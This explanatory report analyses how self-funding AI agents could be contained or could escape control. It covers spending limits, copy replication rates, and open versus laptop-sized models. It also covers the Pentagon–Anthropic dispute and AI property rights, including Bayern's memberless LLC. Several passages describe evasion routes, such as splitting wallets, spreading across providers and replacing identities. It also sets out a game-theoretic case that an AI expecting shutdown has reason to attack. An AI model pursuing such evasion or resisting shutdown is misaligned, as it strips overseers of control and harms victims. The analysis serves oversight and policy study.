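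Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital "mandate" that specifies what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $120 each. The seller and the payment company can then check that the purchase fits the mandate. Both protocols let an agent pay without a person present, as Qu and colleagues note, but AP2 requires somebody to have agreed in advance.

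A spending limit has an advantage over control by funding because it applies to earned money as well as granted money. Suppose a wallet lets an agent spend $50 a day and the agent earns $200 a day. The agent saves $150 a day but still cannot spend more than $50. Clause (c) of section 3094 likewise restricts how officials spend money on covert action, whatever its source.

The $50 daily limit holds only if someone other than the agent can enforce it. If the agent has a key that can raise the limit or move the savings elsewhere, the $50 is only a default that the agent can change. Copies also weaken the limit, because ten agents with separate wallets can together spend $500 a day. A person who wants to contain an agent would need to limit the total spending of all its copies and prevent it from opening its own wallets.

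### Whether refusals can eliminate self-funding agents

Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud providers, platforms and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent that can fund itself could spread across many providers and countries, so no single refusal would end it. Their argument requires that new working copies start faster than old ones are shut down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown).

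Whether an agent can meet this replication-rate condition depends partly on money. Suppose each copy earns $5 a day after running costs, and starting a new copy costs $100 for accounts, deposits and failed attempts. If a copy lasts 25 days on average, it earns $125, enough to start 1.25 new copies, so the number of copies grows. The table shows what happens when sellers change one of these figures.

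| Change | Daily surplus | Cost of a new copy | Average life | New copies per copy | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $100 | 25 days | 1.25 | Grows |
| Stricter identity checks | $5 | $200 | 25 days | 0.63 | Shrinks |
| Faster shutdowns | $5 | $100 | 10 days | 0.50 | Shrinks |
| Higher prices | $3 | $100 | 25 days | 0.75 | Shrinks |

Sellers can therefore reverse the growth without catching every copy, by making the average copy earn less in its lifetime than a replacement costs. An identity check helps even if agents can pay someone to get around it, because the payment raises the cost of a replacement.

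A small group of copies can also die out by chance. If copies start and stop independently and at random, the chance that one agent's descendants all eventually disappear is 1 divided by the average number of new copies each copy makes. If that average is 1.25, the chance is 80%, even though the population grows on average. Starting with ten copies lowers the chance to about 11%.

The claim that controls can reduce the number of agents but not eliminate them is right if people keep releasing new ones. In the case with faster shutdowns, each copy starts a new one every 20 days but lasts only 10, so the number shrinks by 5% a day. If people release two new agents every day, the number settles at about 40, because 5% of 40 is two. But the group then survives only because people keep adding to it, so a government could reduce the number further by acting against those people. Qu and colleagues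 reply that some developers will be anonymous or undeterred by the law, which is plausible for a few releases but less so for thousands.

The condition also assumes that shutdowns happen one at a time. If a thousand copies buy access to the same company's model, the company can stop them all at once when it learns to recognize them. An issuer could do the same to copies that share a wallet. An agent can avoid this only by using several suppliers, which makes it more expensive and harder to run.

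Nobody has measured either rate for a self-funding agent, because no agent has yet covered its running costs with customers' payments. Qu and colleagues add that such agents could matter even if they are rare, and compare them to early malware and networks of hijacked computers. This possibility is a good reason to keep watching for them, but it does not show that refusals are useless.

### The trade-off between earning and hiding

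An agent that wants to avoid refusals needs a model it can run without a seller's cooperation. Its choice of model depends heavily on size.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone has been able to download since August 2025, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good laptop can run it. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, which requires a server with eight H200-class chips. Both models need far fewer than the 760 chips at which the cloud access rule begins to apply.

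The larger model is still expensive for an agent that pays its own bills. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, eight chips cost $2,688 a week, while the freelance agent in the earlier example took in at most $1,600. It could afford the model only by sharing the server with others, which usually means buying answers from a company that runs the model for many customers. That company can refuse to serve the agent, but several others often sell the same open-weight model.

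An agent that runs a small model on a cheap machine can avoid most sellers, but it is less likely to do work that clients accept. The developers of the models that do best on freelance projects keep the weights private. For now, this helps overseers keep control, because an agent has to choose between a model that earns more and one that nobody can take away.

The trade-off will weaken as small models improve. If a model that fits on a laptop can eventually do the work that brings in money, the concentration of chip making will no longer help, because billions of ordinary computers will be able to run it. Theft could also remove the trade-off, since someone who stole a leading model's weights could run it without the developer. But the thief would still need suitable chips, and would have to keep stealing newer models to stay competitive.

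### Whether those who can refuse want to

Control by funding works only if the overseer is willing to cut funds, and withholding compute or payments works only if the seller is willing to refuse. An operator who shares an agent's income loses money by stopping it. Suppose an agent makes a surplus of $500 a week and passes 40% of it to its operator. If the agent also sends misleading invoices that cost strangers $1,000 a week, stopping it costs the operator $200 a week and saves the strangers $1,000. An operator who cares only about money will stop it only if the expected cost of being held responsible is more than $200 a week, or a fifth of the harm. American counties had a similar incentive when they reduced police budgets by the amount the police had seized.

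The sellers also lose income when they refuse, and each refusal makes the business more valuable to any seller still willing to take it. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the November rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on overseas cloud partners before the rule. The same report puts the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million.

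A law that makes every seller refuse can solve part of this problem, because no seller then loses customers to a less careful competitor. But regulators may not be interested in an agent's small purchases, and a provider that earns $40 a week from a customer will not spend much to identify it. The seller most willing to refuse may be one with a reputation to protect, such as a model developer whose name would appear in the news.

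### What the Pentagon gained by refusing to buy

A government can also withhold money from the companies that make AI. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to use its position as a customer to get Anthropic to change the restrictions on its models.

Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth determined on 3 March that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration also canceled the company's other government deals.

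The removal order came only ten days after the Pentagon's demand, but the Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to stop using Claude. A buyer that has built a product into its own systems depends on the seller too, which makes a threat to stop buying harder to carry out.

Anthropic gave two different impressions of the damage that month. Amodei (2026) wrote publicly in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. In court, where it had to show harm, the company described much larger losses. Its executives said that more than $500 million in expected annual public-sector revenue could shrink substantially or disappear, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. One partner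 had switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, ending more than $100 million in anticipated business. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that the chief financial officer estimated the harm to 2026 revenue at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

The company had a reason to reassure customers in the statement and a reason to stress its losses in court, so its later accounts are a better guide than either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. The $500 million at risk was less than 0.4% of its cash. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the government's grant was small and the outside income large, so withdrawing the whole grant could do little.

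The high end of the company's estimate depended on private customers leaving as well. Making other buyers nervous, or forbidding contractors to use a product in their government work, is a different power from stopping spending. Anthropic still considered it serious in the autumn, when it warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

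The courts have mostly considered whether the Pentagon may refuse to buy. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies keep risky technology out of their supply chains. It noted that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for, and that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as intended in a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicted with a California court's decision on a parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case (*The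 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have gained control over which models it and its contractors use for Pentagon work. It did not get Anthropic to accept its terms. A smaller developer that relied on the Pentagon for most of its income might well have given in.

Anthropic depends far more on its suppliers than on any government contract, since it has committed to about $800 billion in compute. A government that could withhold chips from the company would have much more control over it than one that could only stop buying Claude. The export rules of November 2026 do not let the US government withhold chips from an American company's domestic data centers.

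## Whether an AI system may own money, 2014 to 2026

No American law lets an AI system own money. Software can hold the keys to a wallet and spend what is in it, but the money legally belongs to a person, a company or the state. A court can order an owner to pay a debt and may punish one who refuses, but that threat has no effect on software with no known operator.

Some lawyers think company law already allows something close to ownership by software. Legislators in several states have tried to rule it out, while two scholars argue that humans would be safer if highly capable AI systems could own property.

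### Who owns what an agent earns

Holding the keys to a digital wallet is different from owning the money in it. A thief who copies the keys can empty the wallet, but the victim still owns what was inside. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a 2022 addition to a model law that most states have adopted, defines control of a digital asset as something a "person" has. Software is not a person under the code, so it doesn't even have legal control of a wallet whose keys it holds.

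In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe AI systems as the property, under present law, of the companies that create them. When someone else deploys an agent, its earnings normally go to that operator, subject to the developer's terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract made by software can be valid if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A client who hires an AI agent for freelance work is therefore contracting with its operator, who owns the fee.

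An operator who hides still owns the money. If the operator dies, the money passes to the heirs, or to the state if there are none. The heirs own it even if they never find the keys, and meanwhile the agent can keep spending it.

An operator who loses interest also remains the owner, because property counts as abandoned only if the owner means to give it up. Even then, software cannot claim the property, though the next person to take it usually can. State laws that make banks and exchanges hand over dormant accounts after a few years are of little use here, because no bank or exchange holds the agent's wallet, and a wallet that the agent trades from every day is not dormant.

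Courts can act on a wallet without knowing whose it is. After hackers robbed the exchange LCX in 2022, a New York court ordered Circle to freeze about $1.3 million of the stablecoin it issues, held at one address. The court let LCX notify the unknown holder by sending the address a digital token with a link to the court papers. The same method would work against an AI agent's wallet if it held a coin that the issuer could freeze.

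### A company with no human members

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could get most of the benefits of ownership through a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC can own property, make contracts and sue, and its owners, called members, do not usually have to pay its debts. Bayern's method has five steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder writes an operating agreement, the document that governs how the company is run, which requires the company to follow the software's decisions.
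3. The founder transfers money to the company.
4. The founder resigns, leaving the company with no members.
5. Under the operating agreement, the company continues anyway.

The company would then own the money, and the software would decide how to spend it.

The last step is the most doubtful. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006, a model for many state laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The act lets an operating agreement change any rule not on a protected list, and Bayern pointed out that the 90-day rule is not on that list.

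One objection is that an operating agreement is an agreement of the members, so it cannot govern a company that has none. The act partly answers this by making the agreement binding on the company itself. A better objection is that the 90-day grace period is meant to give heirs time to find a new member after a sole owner dies, and a court could refuse to treat it as permission for a company that nobody owns. State laws also differ, and some let a company continue only if the last member's representative agrees.

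Bayern described a second method that avoids the 90-day rule. The founder forms two companies, makes each a member of the other, and resigns from both. Each company then always has a member, though a judge might treat the arrangement as a sham.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and thought the results would be dangerous. He expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is most useful. He also doubted that governments could stop them. American states usually do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration to a more permissive place. States and countries that compete for registrations have little reason to be strict. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report who controls them, but the Treasury exempted American companies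 in March 2025.

To avoid the legal doubts, a founder could keep one human member who always did what the software decided. The CIA used a similar arrangement for its airline, whose Chinese shareholders had signed control of their shares over to the agency. But the human member could take the money, and a court could order them to.

### Laws and bills against AI personhood

By late 2026 Idaho, Utah and Tennessee had laws denying legal personhood to AI. None of these laws directly settles who owns an AI agent's earnings.

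Idaho Code's *Personhood Status*, in force since July 2022, provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that the farming industry brought the issue to the sponsor because it feared legal rights for animals, so AI was not the main concern. The Idaho House passed the bill 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5.

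Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars governmental entities, including courts and the legislature, from granting legal personhood to AI or recognizing it in AI. The law defines personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person, so, read literally, it would also stop a Utah court from treating an AI system as a debtor. Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges the law as vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

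Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, is narrower. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, it clarifies that "person" in the state's code excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type. The House voted 93 to 2 for it.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from "owning property, or bearing liability" and from leading a business. Under the bill, an AI system "is not a person and cannot have legal personhood", according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, an official summary (Strohacker, 2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists committee hearings from October 2025, but the committee had not sent the bill to the full House by April 2026. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the two-year legislative term ends in December.

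A Missouri bill would also bar AI systems from owning property, according to Fox News. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 for a bill that would deny AI legal rights, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill stalled in the Senate.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts nine states with such laws or bills and objects that none has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. It suggests requiring legislators to vote again after ten years. It lists North Dakota among the states that have enacted a ban, but Liebman found that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill.

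A ban on AI systems owning property would mostly restate present law, since they already cannot own it. Ohio's ban on AI systems leading a business would change more, because it targets the second step of Bayern's method. Founders could avoid that ban by registering their companies outside Ohio, since the law of the state where a company is registered normally governs how it is run.

The Idaho and Utah laws do not clearly apply to a company controlled by software, because the company is not itself an AI system. Idaho's law expressly protects corporations and other business entities that the state recognized before July 2022. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI.

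### The case for letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems should have the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Their argument covers only future systems that can do most human work, have goals that conflict with ours, can plan strategically and have at least moderate power. It does not apply to the loss-making agents of 2026.

Under present law, a company that owns an AI system has reason to switch it off or retrain it if its goals only partly match the company's. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, which is worth much less than a replacement at 80%. A system that expects to be replaced has reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to act first. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would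 be better off if neither attacked.

The payoffs below are illustrative, with the humans' payoff first in each pair.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI does not attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI has the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

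Contracts increase the payoff from mutual peace (the top left cell). Humans might supply computing power, for example, in return for a cancer cure. Each trade benefits both sides, and an attack ends all future trade. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to each side and has a 90% chance of continuing from one year to the next. Its expected value is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, which raises each side's payoff from mutual peace to 13. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 5, so neither side gains by attacking first.

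Peace is still not guaranteed in this example. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade also has to be worth more than 2 in total to each side. If the AI gains only 0.1 a year from trading with humans, its expected total gain from trade is 1, so peace is worth 4 to it and attacking is again the better choice.

The argument therefore depends on humans having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI systems could profit from hiring humans even if they were better at every task. A system that earns $1,000 an hour from research would lose money by spending an hour on work it could hire a person to do for $50. This reasoning holds as long as the system cannot run another copy of itself for less than $50 an hour.

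Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would work less well than a right to make contracts. It would benefit the AI only at humans' expense, and humans could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew more powerful. Contracts are easier to trust because each one is small and a court can enforce it. The AI would also need property rights, since it gains nothing from a contract if it cannot keep the payment.

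Owning property would also make it possible to punish an AI system. A system that owns nothing and already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose, but one with savings can be fined. Those savings would, however, weaken control by funding, which works on a body that has no other money.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI system should own its weights and the compute it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take them away. This would weaken the case for property as a basis for punishment, because a court could not seize the system's most valuable assets.

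### The case against

The first objection is that property rights remove a means of control. Suppose an agent has $50,000 in savings and loses $500 a week. Today an operator with the keys can withdraw the savings and stop the agent at once. If the agent owned the money, taking it would be theft, and the agent could run for another 100 weeks. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems might use their rights to gain power, but argue that the incentive to keep trading makes this less likely than it seems.

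*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes to reconcile AI rights with human control through due process and a balancing of rights. But an agent can move its money in seconds, so a court would need to freeze its wallet before holding a hearing.

The second objection is that people could use an AI's legal personality to avoid responsibility. Thad Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as News From The States reports. Suppose a developer gives an agent $100,000 and expects to make $60,000 in profit, but there is a 10% chance that the agent will cause $1 million of harm. If the developer is liable, the expected cost of $100,000 exceeds the profit, so the developer won't release the agent. If victims can claim only the agent's own $100,000, the developer's expected cost falls to $10,000,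 so the developer releases the agent and victims bear the other $90,000 of expected harm.

A developer can already get some of this protection from an ordinary company, but people who run a company remain liable for their own wrongdoing. Courts have also begun to let cases against AI developers proceed. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers over a teenager's suicide.

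Bills in some states would make this responsibility explicit. Ohio's bill sets out when a parent company, manufacturer or developer may be liable, according to Meeker's *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*. A Missouri bill would make an AI system's owner or operator responsible for harm the system causes. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the White House called the Missouri bill's sponsor to discuss softening it.

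### Limited personality with liability for people

Qu and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the law could treat a self-funding agent as a legal person for limited purposes without giving it human-like rights. Victims could then sue it, and courts could fine or restrain it. It might also have to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside in advance to pay for harm.

They recognize that full legal personality could become a liability shield, so they want courts to be able to freeze or seize the agent's assets. They also want people who materially enable or benefit from the agent's deployment to remain liable for harm. This would matter most where those people had left out safeguards the law required.

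The proposal answers the second objection better than the first. It stops a developer from limiting victims' compensation to the agent's money, but an agent would still have money that its sponsor had not granted. The category "materially enable" is also very wide. It could include a cloud provider that rented the agent a server, and a provider that feared paying for every customer's mistakes might refuse harmless agents too.

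### An agent with $100,000 and a judgment against it

Suppose an agent with no known operator has cheated customers out of $150,000, and a court has ordered it to repay them. It holds $70,000 in stablecoins and $30,000 in ether, which no issuer can freeze.

| Approach | Owner of the $100,000 | Whom the victims can pursue | What they can recover without the agent's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | The unknown operator | The operator, or the wallet itself | Up to $70,000 |
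| Company without members | The company | The company | Up to $70,000 |
| Ban on AI personhood | The unknown operator | The operator, or the wallet itself | Up to $70,000 |
| Property rights for AI | The agent | The agent | Up to $70,000 |
| Qu and colleagues' middle course | The agent, for limited purposes | The agent and those who enabled it or profited | Up to $150,000 if the victims find someone who can pay |

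The judgment is useless under present law because software cannot be a defendant. The victims would have to file a new suit against an unnamed operator or the wallet. They could then ask the court to order the stablecoins frozen and paid to them, but they would recover nothing if the agent had already exchanged the coins for ether.

A company without members would at least give claimants a defendant with a name and an address. The court could appoint someone to take over the company's affairs, but that person would still need the keys to access the ether. The founder would not owe the remaining $80,000 merely for setting up the company.

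A ban on AI personhood makes little difference here, because its main benefit is to stop a known operator from blaming the machine, and nobody knows who the operator is.

Property rights might persuade the agent to hand over the ether. Suppose it earns a surplus of $500 a week as a recognized business and would lose its right to enforce contracts if it defied the court. In 60 weeks it would earn the $30,000 it saved by refusing, so an agent that planned further ahead than that would have reason to pay. But if it can open a new wallet under a new name for $100, it can keep the ether and go on trading. Fines will deter an agent only if it cannot cheaply replace its identity.

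Victims could recover the most under the middle course, but only if they can find someone besides the agent to hold liable. Suppose payment records lead them to an investor who received $40,000 of the agent's profits. The victims would recover $110,000 in total if the investor had to return only that sum, or everything if the investor were liable for the whole shortfall. Qu and colleagues do not specify how much each person would owe.

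A bond would pay the victims without anyone finding the keys, but an operator who hides from the courts is unlikely to post one voluntarily. The requirement would be harder to avoid if cloud providers demanded proof of a bond before renting out a server. An agent could still look for a provider that did not ask for proof.
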